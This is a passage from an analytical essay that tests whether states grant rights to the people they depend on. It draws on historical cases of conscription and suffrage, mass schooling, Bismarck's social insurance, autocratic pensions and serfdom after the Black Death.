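The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy uses the word "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn its military service into rights and other rewards. As a deputy, Diagne could bargain in Paris for his voters before they enlisted. The men from the interior had nobody in parliament to hold the government to its promises, and France could replace those who refused to serve by raiding another district.

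About 1.4 million Indians served in the First World War, officially as volunteers, though local officials in Punjab put heavy pressure on villages. In August 1917 Britain promised gradual progress towards self-government, and a 1919 law created elected provincial councils with limited powers. Roughly one adult man in ten could vote for them. In most provinces, former soldiers could vote even if they would not otherwise have qualified, so military service earned some Indians a small share of power.

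Most soldiers' families got nothing of the kind. In 1919 the government also extended its wartime powers to imprison people without trial. That April, a crowd gathered in Amritsar, in Punjab, the province that had supplied the most soldiers. Indian soldiers under a British officer fired on the crowd and killed at least 379 people.

### Prussia and Russia

Prussia conscripted its men for a century without giving them an equal vote. In 1849, after defeating a revolution, the king decreed a three-class franchise for the lower house of the Prussian parliament. Officials ranked the voters in each district by how much direct tax they paid. The richest men, who together paid the first third of the tax, formed the first class, those who paid the next third formed the second, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose the same number of electors, who chose the members of the house.

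The voting system weighted men's votes by the tax they paid, regardless of military service. In 1849 the first class contained 4.7 per cent of voters and the last 82.7 per cent, so a rich man's vote counted for more than 17 times as much as a poor man's. Men also had to vote aloud, in front of employers and landlords. In 1908 the Social Democrats won nearly a quarter of the votes but only seven of the 443 seats.

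Defenders of the bargain can point out that the same men had an equal vote in elections to the national parliament, the Reichstag. Ingesson and colleagues count this as a supporting case because Otto von Bismarck extended the vote to all men over 25 across the new German Empire in 1871, after the war with France. But the North German Confederation, which included Prussia, had used this franchise since 1867, before the war. Bismarck had adopted it largely because he expected conservative peasants to outvote the liberals. The Reichstag also could not choose or dismiss the government, and Prussia's rulers kept the unequal system for Prussia's own parliament, where they had more to lose.

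Ticchi and Vindigni would expect something like this from a state with powerful neighbours on several sides. They argue that Prussia formed an effective mass army mainly through social and economic concessions, with only marginal political reform. Their argument explains the Prussian case, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can fit both states that extended the vote and states that refused, depending on how large the threat was. Nobody can measure that threat precisely enough to rule out whichever estimate suits the theory.

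The First World War finally put Prussia's rulers under pressure to reward military service with greater voting rights. In April 1917 the emperor promised to reform the franchise after the war, and in July he accepted that the vote should be equal. In May 1918, after nearly four years of war, the Prussian lower house rejected equal suffrage. Its members had been elected under the three-class system and stood to lose power. The system ended in November, when Germany lost the war and sailors, soldiers and workers overthrew the monarchy.

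Russia's rulers conceded even less. From 1874 nearly all young men were liable for up to six years of active service, but the country had no elected national parliament for another three decades. Tsar Nicholas II agreed to create one in October 1905, after losing a war to Japan and while strikes, mutinies and peasant risings spread across the country. Soldiers on active service could not vote for the new parliament, which suggests that the vote was not a reward for fighting, although the case would appear to support the bargain in a dataset that recorded only conscription, war and voting. In 1907, once the army had restored order, the tsar changed the electoral law to favour landowners.

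### The reforms of 1917 to 1920

Many countries gave more people the vote around the end of the First World War. Gratitude or need could explain this, but so could defeat or fear of revolution. The table compares changes in men's voting rights in six places.

| Place | Part in the war | Change for men |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Neutral | All men could vote from 1917 |
| Britain | Won | Nearly all men could vote from 1918 |
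| Italy | Won | All men over 21, and younger men who had fought, could vote by 1919 |
| Belgium | Occupied, but on the winning side | Richer and better educated men lost their extra votes in 1919 |
| Romania | Beaten in 1918, but ended on the winning side | All men gained the vote in 1918 |
| Prussia | Lost, then had a revolution | Votes became equal in November 1918 |

Defeat was not necessary for extending the vote, because Britain, Italy and Belgium were all on the winning side. But it mattered in Prussia, where it removed the people who had blocked reform.

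Fear of revolution is harder to rule out. The British conference agreed its proposals in January 1917, about six weeks before revolution broke out in Russia, so that revolution can't have prompted them, though it may have helped the bill through Parliament. But in Romania, King Ferdinand promised his peasant soldiers land and a say in public affairs in April 1917, just after the tsar fell. He needed these men to keep fighting, and they were serving alongside Russian troops who had begun to form revolutionary committees. Need and fear grew together, and we can't tell from the historical record how much each contributed. Belgium's leaders agreed on equal votes in November 1918, days after the German soldiers occupying Brussels mutinied. Belgian workers had also been holding general strikes for equal suffrage since 1893.

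The Dutch case fits neither explanation well. The Netherlands had kept a large conscript army on alert since 1914, but it never entered the war. Its religious parties accepted votes for all men, and in return liberals and socialists accepted equal public funding for religious schools. Denmark, Norway and Sweden also stayed neutral, though Ticchi and Vindigni list all four countries among those that adopted universal suffrage during or after major wars. Citizens of these countries can't have earned the vote by fighting, so imitation or long-running campaigns at home must explain at least part of the change.

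Some of the new voters soon lost the right to choose their government. Italy was a dictatorship by the late 1920s. Germany kept universal suffrage after the peace treaty of 1919 banned conscription, which suggests that the vote could outlast the state's need for soldiers. The Nazis ended free elections in 1933, and Hitler didn't restore them when he brought back conscription in 1935.

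## Why states built mass schooling

A state that needs soldiers and workers has a reason to start preparing them in childhood. Kulveit and colleagues list universal public education among the things states provide because they depend on their citizens, citing a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues there that rulers in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schools after mass violence frightened them, because they hoped schools would teach children to obey. She accepts that industry and foreign wars also led some governments to build schools, so she doesn't rule out Kulveit and colleagues' explanation, but her article contains little evidence that states built schools because their citizens were useful to them.

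### Workers, soldiers or subjects

A government that faces no elections might still pay for village schools for any of the reasons below. Each reason predicts something different about when the schools would be built and what they would teach.

| What the state wants | When schooling should expand | What children should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | As industry grows | Reading, arithmetic and technical subjects |
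| Capable, loyal soldiers | After a foreign war, or when a neighbour looks dangerous | A common language and patriotism |
| Obedient subjects | After riots, rebellions or civil war | Religion, morals and respect for authority |

Demand for skilled workers explains the early cases poorly. England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged behind the rest of Europe in primary schooling, while Prussia and Austria began expanding their schools before they had much industry. Demand for skills explains twentieth-century cases better. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) describes how Stalin's government expanded primary schooling to supply workers for its five-year plans, and how China's Communist Party taught practical technical skills in the 1950s. Both governments also used schools to make children willing to work and fight for their country.

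More schooling doesn't guarantee more skill. Across countries, Paglayan finds a correlation of only 0.07 between young people's average years of schooling and students' maths performance. Those figures come from around 2010, so they aren't direct evidence of why anyone founded the schools, but they are a reason not to assume that a state that fills classrooms is trying to raise productivity.

### Prussia

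Prussia's kings were early to order children into school. In 1717 Frederick William I told parents to send their children to school where one existed, though many villages had none. His son Frederick II issued a general regulation for rural schools, the *Generallandschulreglement*, in August 1763. Johann Hecker, a Protestant pastor who trained teachers in Berlin, drafted the regulation, which required boys and girls to attend from age five until they were 13 or 14. Two years later Johann Felbiger, an abbot, wrote a similar regulation for Catholic schools in Silesia, a province Frederick had taken from Austria.

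In 1754, before the Seven Years War began, Frederick II approved plans similar to Prussia's 1763 school regulation. Melton's *Absolutism and the Eighteenth-Century Origins of Compulsory Schooling in Prussia and Austria* traces the king's interest in schooling to peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s. Scholars have often used Prussia to show that military competition produces schools, and the 1763 regulation did come six months after the war ended.

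The king's choice of curriculum also suggests that control was a motive. Children had to learn the essentials of Christianity and how to read and write. Frederick told his education minister that country teachers should teach the young religion and morals, and educate them enough that they would not steal or murder. He feared that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities and try to become clerks. His advisers' solution was to give rural schools a separate curriculum that would be worthless for finding work in a city, according to a passage from Paglayan's *Raised to Obey* (2024) quoted in Econlib's review, *Obedience School*. Hecker and Felbiger argued that a pupil who had come to see obedience as useful and right would keep obeying when nobody was there to force him.

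Frederick needed these peasants to grow food, pay taxes and supply the army with conscripts. He needed them to stay in their villages and keep doing this, so he had reason both to school them and to limit what they learned.

Later Prussian governments had other motives. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reformers such as Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted schools to form independent and patriotic citizens. In 1828 a general reported that factory districts could not supply enough fit recruits, and a decree of 1839 banned children under nine from factories and required some schooling before older children could work there. Historians disagree about how much the general's report mattered. By the 1840s about four in five children attended school, but revolution still broke out in 1848. The king blamed the teachers, and regulations of 1854 narrowed teacher training and concentrated village schooling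 on religion and basic skills. Prussia therefore gives some support to the military explanation after 1806, but the earlier decree that made its schools famous is better explained by fear of disorder.

### Schools before votes

Paglayan (2021) tested a different belief, that governments built schools because poor people got the vote and demanded them. She recorded when central governments in 33 European and Latin American countries first funded, managed or regulated primary schools, and compared those dates with when each country became democratic. The table shows the average gap between the two.

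| Step by the central government | Before the first democracy | Before all men could vote |
|---|---|---|
| First intervention in primary schooling | 107 years | 91 years |
| First law making it compulsory | 52 years | 36 years |

She then used enrolment figures for 109 countries between 1820 and 2010. In the countries that became democratic, an average of 70 per cent of children already attended primary school just before the change. In three-quarters of these countries, most children were in school five years before it.

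Earlier researchers had found that enrolment rose after countries became democratic, which is true but misleading, because it was rising almost everywhere. Paglayan's main comparison is

effect of democracy = change in enrolment where democracy arrived − change where it did not.

If, hypothetically, enrolment rose from 70 to 80 per cent in new democracies and from 60 to 70 per cent in countries that stayed autocratic, the new democracies alone would suggest an effect of ten points, but comparing the two groups would give an effect of zero. In her data, tracking each country over time without allowing for the worldwide trend suggests that democracy raised enrolment by 30 percentage points. Once she allows for the trend, the estimate falls to −2.4 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

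The average includes some places where democracy had a real effect. Where most children had no school before democracy arrived, enrolment grew faster afterwards on two of Paglayan's three measures of democracy, but this group was only a quarter of the democratising countries. In the others, most voters' children already had a primary school, and democracy was followed by growth in secondary education.

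Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit pressure on states matters more than elections. These results partly support that view, since something other than elections must have led states to build most of the schools, but the results don't show what it was. Some dictators relied on poor people's support. Paglayan cites Dulce Manzano's finding that 46 per cent of dictatorships between 1960 and 2000 had a left-wing ideology that favoured the poor.

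### After civil wars

Paglayan's 2022 article examines school enrolment after civil wars to test whether fear of disorder led states to expand schooling. Of 40 countries in Europe and Latin America with enrolment data going back as far as 1828, 23 had a civil war that she could study. Twelve of those wars took place under governments that were undemocratic before, during and after the fighting. In these 12 countries, an average of 20 per cent of children aged 5 to 14 attended primary school just before the war. Twenty years after the war began, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than she would have expected from the trend in countries without a civil war.

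Before the wars, enrolment followed much the same trend in both groups, which makes the comparison more credible. Banking crises had no such effect, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from crises in general. It also doesn't depend on wars that brought liberals to power. However, the comparison covers only 12 wars, and other changes in those countries at the same time could have raised enrolment. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children to school, not just on what the government provides.

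Paglayan therefore examined one war in detail. In January 1859, rebels in Atacama, a mining province in northern Chile, rose against the conservative president, Manuel Montt. They wanted lower taxes on mineral exports, a weaker presidency and less Church involvement in the state. They outnumbered his forces four to one at first, but the government defeated them in May. In his annual speeches to Congress before the war, Montt had mentioned primary schools only briefly and with satisfaction. A month after the war ended, he told Congress that the schools were inadequate and blamed the disorder on the ignorance and bad habits of the masses.

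Congress had failed to pass national school bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860. Most of the new effort went to Atacama. Provinces where the revolt was quickly defeated got barely more schools than provinces that had not revolted. Paglayan estimates that Atacama would have had 26 per cent fewer primary schools if it had not challenged the government.

Paglayan thinks the government was not trying to placate the rebels, because they objected to the Church's influence and the law made Christian doctrine part of every pupil's education. School inspectors also repeatedly reported that parents were indifferent to schooling. The need to train miners doesn't explain the expansion on its own either, since neighbouring Coquimbo also depended on copper and silver mining and had no comparable expansion. These are good arguments, but they rest on one province, and inspectors may have misjudged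 what poor parents wanted. A government can also want schools both to please parents and to discipline children.

France followed a similar sequence. It had two years of popular unrest, during which some members of the National Guard joined the rebels they were supposed to suppress. In 1833 the education minister, François Guizot, then won a law that made every town maintain a primary school. Enrolment rose from 32 per cent in 1832 to 71 per cent by 1848, when another revolution ended the monarchy he served. Paglayan's claim is about what rulers hoped schools would do, and the French and Prussian cases show that rulers could be wrong.

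She goes further in her book than in the article, claiming that the main purpose of national primary education was to shape the moral character of the lower classes and prevent mass violence. She told UC San Diego that pupils learned to spell words such as "duty" and "order", and that marching in lines and asking permission trained them to comply. The Cato Institute's review, also titled *Raised to Obey*, calls her historical evidence powerful but suggests she may go too far in blaming indoctrination for what happens in schools today.

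The United States fits the theory less well. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the campaign for common schools began. The country never adopted a national curriculum, and its Civil War didn't set off the school-building that followed internal conflicts elsewhere. Southern states did start school systems after the war, but newly enfranchised Black voters had pressed for them, so those schools were much closer to a concession than Frederick's were.

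### Foreign enemies

Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) make the best statistical case for the military explanation in *Education and military rivalry*. They combined 150 years of data on European countries with data on a larger set of countries since the Second World War. Governments tended to invest more in education when they faced military threats, and this response was stronger in democracies. Yet democratic institutions in themselves were associated with lower investment in education.

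The last finding agrees with Paglayan's conclusion that voting does not explain why most primary schools were built. The response to threats supports the dependence claim more directly, because a government preparing for war has a clear use for healthy, literate and patriotic recruits. But the link between threats and schooling is still only an association, and threats may matter less outside Europe. Only about a quarter of Latin America's wars between 1810 and 1900 were between states, yet many of its governments were building school systems during that period.

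Foreign and domestic threats can also arrive together. In 1871, France lost a war to Prussia and its German allies. Just afterward, radicals in Paris set up a revolutionary government, the Commune, and the French army killed thousands of people in destroying it. France made primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882. French politicians had reason to want both better soldiers and less rebellious workers, so a researcher who records only the war or only the uprising will attribute the reforms to just one of these motives.

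### A benefit without a concession

A state that needs people may spend heavily on controlling them as well as on their welfare, and neither kind of spending gives them a say in how they are governed. Frederick used schools for control, and Otto von Bismarck later hoped to use social insurance the same way. Children may still gain a great deal from such spending. A peasant's daughter who learned to read could use the skill for purposes the king had never intended. But she and her parents had not won her schooling by threatening to withhold anything from him, and the law gave them no right to refuse it or to decide what she read.

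Defenders of the dependence claim could reply that Frederick wanted obedience because he needed taxes and recruits, so the schools still followed from need. That is plausible for Prussia. It supports the prediction that states will spend money on people they need, but not the prediction that they will do what those people want. In Chile or France, a ruler who feared a crowd would have had reason to school its children even if he had no use for its labour.

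South Korea and Taiwan look like better cases for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but demand for factory workers is a poor explanation of how near-universal primary schooling began in South Korea. The country's 1948 constitution made elementary schooling compulsory, and more than nine in ten children attended by the end of the 1950s, before the export boom of the 1960s. Parents valued schooling enough to pay much of the cost themselves. Demand for factory workers explains the later growth of vocational schools much better.

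In Taiwan, most children attended primary school by the last years of Japanese rule, which ended in 1945. The Nationalist government that took over killed thousands of people when it crushed an uprising in 1947. Its schools then taught in Mandarin, which most islanders did not speak at home, and punished pupils who used their own languages. In 1968 it extended compulsory schooling from six years to nine, which also suited a fast-industrialising economy. In the same year South Korea's military-backed government issued a national education charter for pupils to memorise, and it soon added military training in high schools. Both states wanted their schools to produce productive workers, loyal subjects, and soldiers to face a communist enemy.

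Neither government treated political rights as something it owed people in return for their contributions. South Koreans worked, paid taxes and served as conscripts for decades under authoritarian rule, and won direct presidential elections in 1987 only after enormous street protests. Taiwan kept martial law until the same year and first elected its president directly in 1996. Schooling may well have helped, since students led protests that brought down one South Korean president in 1960 and played a large part in those of 1987. If so, educated people forced the government to give way using abilities it had paid to develop for other purposes. But mass schooling does not reliably bring political rights, even after two generations. China began its great expansion of primary schooling in the 1950s, and its people still cannot vote the Communist Party out of office.

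## Bismarck's social insurance

In the 1880s the German Empire became the first country to make millions of workers join national insurance schemes for sickness, accidents, and old age. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced the laws while his government was trying to suppress the workers' party. German industry needed these workers' labour and rulers feared their organisations, and either reason could explain why the state helped them.

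### The three laws

The table summarises the rules as Khoudour-Castéras (2004), in *The Impact of Bismarck's Social Legislation on German Emigration*, describes them.

| Law | Who had to join | Who paid | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness (1883) | Industrial workers earning under 2,000 marks a year | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Medical treatment and sick pay for up to 13 weeks |
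| Accidents (1884) | Industrial workers, then farm workers from 1886 | Employers | Two-thirds of earnings for total disability, and payments to widows and orphans |
| Invalidity and old age (1889) | Most wage earners, including farm workers and servants | Workers and employers equally, plus the state | A small pension for people who could no longer work or had reached 70 |

*Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting 2025) puts sick pay at at least half the local wage. Khoudour-Castéras puts it at three-quarters, which was the most a local fund could choose to pay.

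In 1891 a factory worker on the average industrial wage earned 654 marks, or about 2.18 marks for each of 300 working days. The average member paid about 11 marks into a sickness fund that year, and employers added about 5. If this worker fell ill for four weeks, he missed 24 working days and lost 52 marks in wages. A fund paying the minimum gave him nothing for the first three days and half his wage for the other 21, or about 23 marks, and it also paid for his doctor and medicine. If an accident at work left him permanently unable to earn, he received 436 marks a year. If the cause was a disease, the average pension was only about 114 marks, or 17 per cent of his wage. The average old-age pension was 124 marks, but it began at 70, and only about a third of the Germans who died after the age of 15 in the early 1900s had reached that age.

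The state's main role was to make membership compulsory, and it spent very little on the system. Between 1885 and 1913, employers paid 45 per cent of the system's income, workers 40 per cent and the state 5 per cent, with interest making up the rest.

### A banned party that could still win votes

The government introduced the Anti-Socialist Laws in 1878, after two men tried to kill the emperor, and kept them in force until 1890. It blamed the Socialist Workers' Party for the attacks without clear evidence. Within a year it had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications. But socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals, and nearly all men over 25 had an equal vote in those elections, unlike in elections to Prussia's own parliament. Men on poor relief couldn't vote, but insurance benefits didn't count as poor relief, so an insured worker who fell ill could keep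 his vote.

This makes the empire a mixed case. The Reichstag couldn't dismiss Bismarck, but he needed it to pass his laws. In 1881 he wanted the government to pay part of the cost of accident insurance so that workers would feel indebted to the state. The Reichstag refused, and employers paid instead. Workers therefore had some leverage as voters, whatever their value to the economy. *Democratization and the Size of Government* (Aidt and Jensen, 2013) finds that governments in Western Europe spent more per person as more men gained the vote between 1820 and 1913. German men could already vote before the 1880s, so an extension of the vote can't explain why the insurance laws came then, but the fact that workers could vote does help explain why Bismarck cared what they thought.

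### Bismarck's motive and other people's plans

In 1881 Bismarck was open about wanting to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed" (Kersting's translation). Three years later he told the Reichstag that even the modest social reforms made so far would not exist without Social Democracy and the fear it caused. That statement credited his enemies, who later quoted it in their election campaigns, and it is good evidence that fear of the socialists drove the timing of the reforms.

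Older institutions do more than fear to explain why the government chose compulsory insurance funds. A regulation of 1776 had given miners in parts of Prussia free treatment and sick pay, and Prussia had encouraged funds for craftsmen and factory workers since the 1840s. Kersting estimates that about 35 per cent of Prussia's blue-collar workers already had health insurance before the 1883 law. In *The Origin of the Welfare State in England and Germany* (2007), the historian E. P. Hennock treats the sickness law largely as an extension of these Prussian arrangements, and traces the accident law to the failings of an 1871 law on employers' liability.

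Under that 1871 law, most injured workers had to prove that their employer was at fault. This led to lawsuits that were costly for workers and bitter for both sides. Louis Baare, who ran a large steel company in Bochum, proposed accident insurance to the government in 1880. Many big employers already ran their own sickness funds, hoping to make workers more productive and loyal and to keep them out of unions. These funds are the best evidence in the German case for the dependence claim, because the employers were paying to keep workers they needed. But the employers were also trying to prevent strikes, and most smaller firms didn't follow their example until the law required it.

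Reformers supplied ideas and staff. Theodor Lohmann, an official with strong Protestant convictions, worked on the laws until he fell out with Bismarck over accident insurance. The Verein für Socialpolitik, which academics founded in the early 1870s, pressed for social reform, and the Catholic Centre Party helped pass the sickness law. George Steinmetz's *Regulating the Social* (1993) puts more weight on officials, the limits they worked within and how they imagined the "social question". None of these groups was new in 1883, so their influence explains the content of the laws better than the timing.

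### Did the state want healthier workers?

Bismarck was willing to compensate workers who had lost their health, but he blocked attempts to stop factories from injuring and exhausting them. This suggests that a fit workforce was not his main aim. *The Military Origins of Labor Protection Legislation in Imperial Germany* (Dörr, Grawe and Obinger, 2020) describes how he opposed shorter working hours, a ban on Sunday work and stronger factory inspection. He thought such rules would weaken employers' authority over their workers and make German industry less competitive.

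The army's need for recruits doesn't explain his choice either. Members of the Reichstag often argued that factory work left young men unfit to serve, and Dörr and colleagues find that such arguments became more important over time. But they were never the main reason for labour protection before the First World War. Senior officers also disagreed about reform. In 1890, after Wilhelm II had decided to reform factory law, a general from the war ministry told the emperor's advisers that the army had a special interest in limiting child labour. Alfred von Waldersee, the chief of the general staff, repeatedly warned against conceding too much to the socialists.

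Another version of the argument from need concerns emigration. About 540,000 Germans reached the United States between 1880 and 1882, when wages there were far higher. Khoudour-Castéras argues that industrial growth and the war with France had made the authorities more aware of the value of labour, and that insurance was partly meant to discourage emigration. If so, German workers had leverage because they could leave, the same kind of leverage that Bates and Lien attributed to merchants.

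Emigration fell from 4.6 people per thousand in 1882 to 2.4 in 1885 and 0.4 in 1913. The wage gap with America hardly changed, so it can't account for the fall. Khoudour-Castéras treats insurance benefits as an "indirect wage" and finds that adding them to ordinary pay helps explain the emigration rate. The published version, *Welfare State and Labor Mobility* (2008), concludes that the laws played a key role in the decline.

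There are good reasons to doubt that insurance played so large a role. Much of the drop in emigration came before the sickness funds started paying under the new law in December 1884, and it followed the end of an American boom. The benefits were worth less than 3 per cent of net wages in 1885 and still under 6 per cent in 1913. Khoudour-Castéras replies that cautious people may have valued the security at more than it cost, which is plausible but hard to test. The sickness law also left out farm workers, and a text in *Causes and Effects of Emigration from Germany*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes the emigrants as mainly farm labourers who wanted land of their own. Insurance may have kept some industrial workers in Germany, but in the early 1880s it can't have done much for the farm labourers who were most eager to leave.

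The sickness law's coverage fits better with fear of the socialists as a motive. The law covered the industrial workers whom the socialists were recruiting but left out the poorest people in the countryside, whom landlords could still control. The later laws fit this explanation less well because they also covered farm workers.

### Did it win workers over?

Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. The party's share of the national vote shows how that went.

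| Election | 1881 | 1884 | 1887 | 1890 | 1893 | 1898 | 1903 | 1907 | 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist vote | 6.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 23.3% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% | 34.8% |

By 1890 the socialists had more votes than any other party, and Bismarck resigned that year. We can't judge the effect of the insurance laws from these figures, because the number of industrial workers was growing and the socialists might have gained even more votes without the laws.

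Kersting separates out the effect of the sickness law by using the fact that it changed little where older funds already insured most workers. He compared 229 Prussian constituencies over seven elections between 1874 and 1890, adjusting for the share of blue-collar workers in each. For every extra percentage point of the population that the law newly insured, the socialist vote rose by about 0.8 points after 1883. The socialists would therefore gain about 1.6 points more in a constituency where the law newly insured 7 per cent of people than in an otherwise similar one where it newly insured 5 per cent. That is large compared with their average gain of about two points between 1881 and 1884.

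Before the law, the socialist vote followed similar trends in both kinds of constituency, which supports Kersting's interpretation that the law caused the difference. His method can't detect any effect the law had on the socialist vote in all constituencies alike, or show how people who were already insured reacted. There is also weaker evidence that the parties backing Bismarck lost votes.

The socialists gained support from workers in October 1884, even though the party had voted against the law. The new funds hadn't opened yet, so their payments can't explain the gain. Kersting thinks that voters credited the socialists with forcing the government to act, and that the party kept this credit by becoming more practical. The law was meant to weaken the party, but it also gave the socialists something legal to organise. Workers could choose a mutual fund that they ran themselves, though employers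 paid nothing towards it. The socialists held more than a thousand events to promote these funds, and around 800,000 workers belonged to one in 1885, almost a fifth of everyone insured.

Some historians still count the policy as a success, because the party grew less radical as it grew more popular. By 1914 tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies, and that August the party's deputies voted to fund the war. Kersting's evidence for this moderation is mostly about how the party's leaders behaved. Other causes may explain the moderation, since socialist parties elsewhere also moved towards reform as they won seats.

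### Longer lives

Whatever the motive, the sickness law seems to have saved lives. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) compares deaths among blue-collar workers with deaths among public servants, whose access to health care the law didn't change. The two groups' death rates had moved together before 1884. The paper estimates that by 1900 insurance had cut blue-collar mortality by 6.2 to 11.4 per cent, or between a quarter and nearly half of the total fall in that group.

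Bauernschuster and colleagues ran a second test because people can change jobs, and a worker who avoids an infection also protects his neighbours. They related each county's share of blue-collar workers before the law to deaths in its whole population. By this estimate, insurance explains about a sixth of the fall in mortality up to 1904.

Fewer deaths from infectious diseases, especially tuberculosis, accounted for most of the decline in mortality. Germany had no antibiotics and few vaccines at the time, so treatment can't have done much. The decline was associated with what the funds spent on doctors, not with what they spent on sick pay. Bauernschuster and colleagues suggest that doctors taught families who had rarely seen one before how to stop infections from spreading. The wives and children of insured workers also became less likely to die.

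This result is poor evidence that Bismarck intended it, although a government that needed workers would have welcomed it. Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium only in 1882, and the law's drafters could not have known how useful the new knowledge would be.

### Pensions in autocracies

Germany was not unusual in offering pensions without full democracy. Using data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen find in *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017) that autocracies are no less likely than democracies to have old-age pensions, though their pensions cover a narrower part of the population. They also find that autocracies with pensions are less likely to collapse.

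Knutsen and Rasmussen describe these pensions as club goods, or benefits shared only by members of a group. A ruler directs them to the groups whose support he needs. Cash handouts would reward the same people, but he could stop them the next year. A pension law makes his promise more credible because it creates officials, records and people who expect to be paid. This addresses the commitment problem without giving anyone the vote.

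The design of early pensions supports the same conclusion. Grünewald (2022), in *Power consolidation with welfare designs*, finds that nondemocratic governments introducing their first pensions were more likely than democracies to choose social insurance, which ties benefits to membership of a scheme. Social insurance lets a government favour particular groups and gives their members a stake in the state. Early pensions tended to cover more people in democracies and to pay more per recipient elsewhere.

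Some of this evidence supports the dependence claim, since a regime that looks after officials and soldiers first is looking after people it needs. But they could also overthrow it, so we can't tell from this pattern whether they get pensions for their work or for the danger they pose. The link between pensions and a regime's survival is uncertain too, since a regime that expects to last has more reason to set up a pension scheme. Bismarck also doesn't quite fit the theory, because his laws were aimed at people likely to vote for his opponents, while the monarchy's core supporters, such as officers and landowners, had little use for sick pay.

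### The Bolshevik threat

The Russian Revolution of 1917 offers a better way to separate fear from need, because it frightened governments in other countries without changing their need for labour. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen argue that the revolution, and the founding of the Communist International in 1919, convinced elites elsewhere that their own workers might follow. They measure the threat in each country partly by whether its labour movement had representatives at the International's founding congress in Moscow. Countries facing a greater threat shortened working hours and expanded social programmes by more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. But countries represented at the congress probably also had stronger labour movements, which might have won reforms through elections anyway.

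They study Norway most closely. Norway had stayed out of the war and was already a democracy, but its Labour Party joined the Communist International in 1919, and parliament passed an eight-hour day that year. When parliament passed an old-age pension law in 1923, the Conservative minister responsible denied that it had anything to do with socialism and called it "policy aimed at the preservation of society!" The law never took effect because the government said it couldn't afford it, and Norwegians didn't get a national pension until the 1930s.

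In Germany, the state's need for workers and its fear of them led to concessions at different times. In December 1916, when the army was desperate for munitions, a new law made men between 17 and 60 who weren't in uniform liable for war work. To get it through the Reichstag, the government had to accept elected workers' committees in larger firms and give trade unions an official role. This is the clearest German case of workers gaining something because the state needed their labour, although the law also compelled them to work and their gains depended on a parliament that could bargain for them.

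The eight-hour day came two years later, when the war was over and the munitions factories had no more orders. Employers had resisted it for decades, but they accepted it in November 1918, within a week of the revolution that brought down the monarchy. By the end of 1923, with unemployment high and the unions much weaker, the government was letting employers lengthen the working day again.

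## Needed workers without rights in the American South and South Africa

A government or employer that runs short of workers can offer them more, as Germany did in 1916, or it can stop them from leaving. Landowners in the American South and mining companies in South Africa depended on black workers for generations. For most of that time, the law held down these workers' pay and made it hard for them to leave, and few could vote.

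### Scarce peasants after the Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. This made peasants scarce, so lords should have had to treat the survivors better if the dependence claim is right. Serfdom did fade in most of western Europe over the next century or two. Serfs were peasants who owed their lord labour and payments and couldn't leave his land without permission. In much of eastern Europe, however, lords later demanded more labour from peasants and tied them more tightly to the land.

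Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained why a scarcity of workers might make peasants less free. When there is plenty of good land for anyone to farm, a peasant won't work for a landowner for less than he could make on his own farm, and a landowner who pays him that much has nothing left for himself. The landowner can then live off his estate without working only if the peasants can't leave it. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

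His main example was Russia, where peasants could still move in 1550. Moscow was fighting long wars and couldn't pay enough soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates to live off. Its conquests along the Volga then drew peasants away from those estates, and by the mid-1600s the government had ended their right to move. Russia's need for soldiers led it to take away peasants' freedom, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about armies and rights.

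Domar admitted that his idea explained little about England after the Black Death. He suggested that landlords there were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract other landlords' peasants.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows how scarcity can lead to either result. In its model, an employer decides how much to spend on force, such as guards, and what reward to offer for successful work. A worker who refuses the job gets what he could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do him before he escapes. Force therefore lets the employer offer a smaller reward. Force saves him most when he wants people to work hard, because hard workers succeed more often, so he pays the reward more often.

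When workers become scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. Each worker's effort is then worth more, which makes force more worthwhile. But scarcity also raises wages in places where the worker might go instead, such as towns. A worker with better alternatives costs more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and has less use for force. Roughly, coercion rises and falls with the gap

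*P* × *x* − *u*,

where *P* is the price of grain, *x* is what a worker can produce and *u* is what he could earn elsewhere. The table uses invented numbers for a worker who can produce ten sacks.

| | Price of a sack | Value of ten sacks | Earnings elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After it, near strong towns | 11 | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| After it, far from strong towns | 14 | 140 | 70 | 70 |

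The plague makes workers scarcer whether or not there are strong towns nearby, but it gives lords more reason to use force only where there are none. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this fits eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and western buyers wanted its grain. Their model also implies that a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, who gains more by forcing him to work.

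In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) tested these ideas on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a tax register from 1757. The villages shared the same crown and the same laws on serfdom, so national politics can't explain the differences between them. Lords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, though the effect was moderate. The crown banned landlords from competing for serfs with better terms, such as less work.

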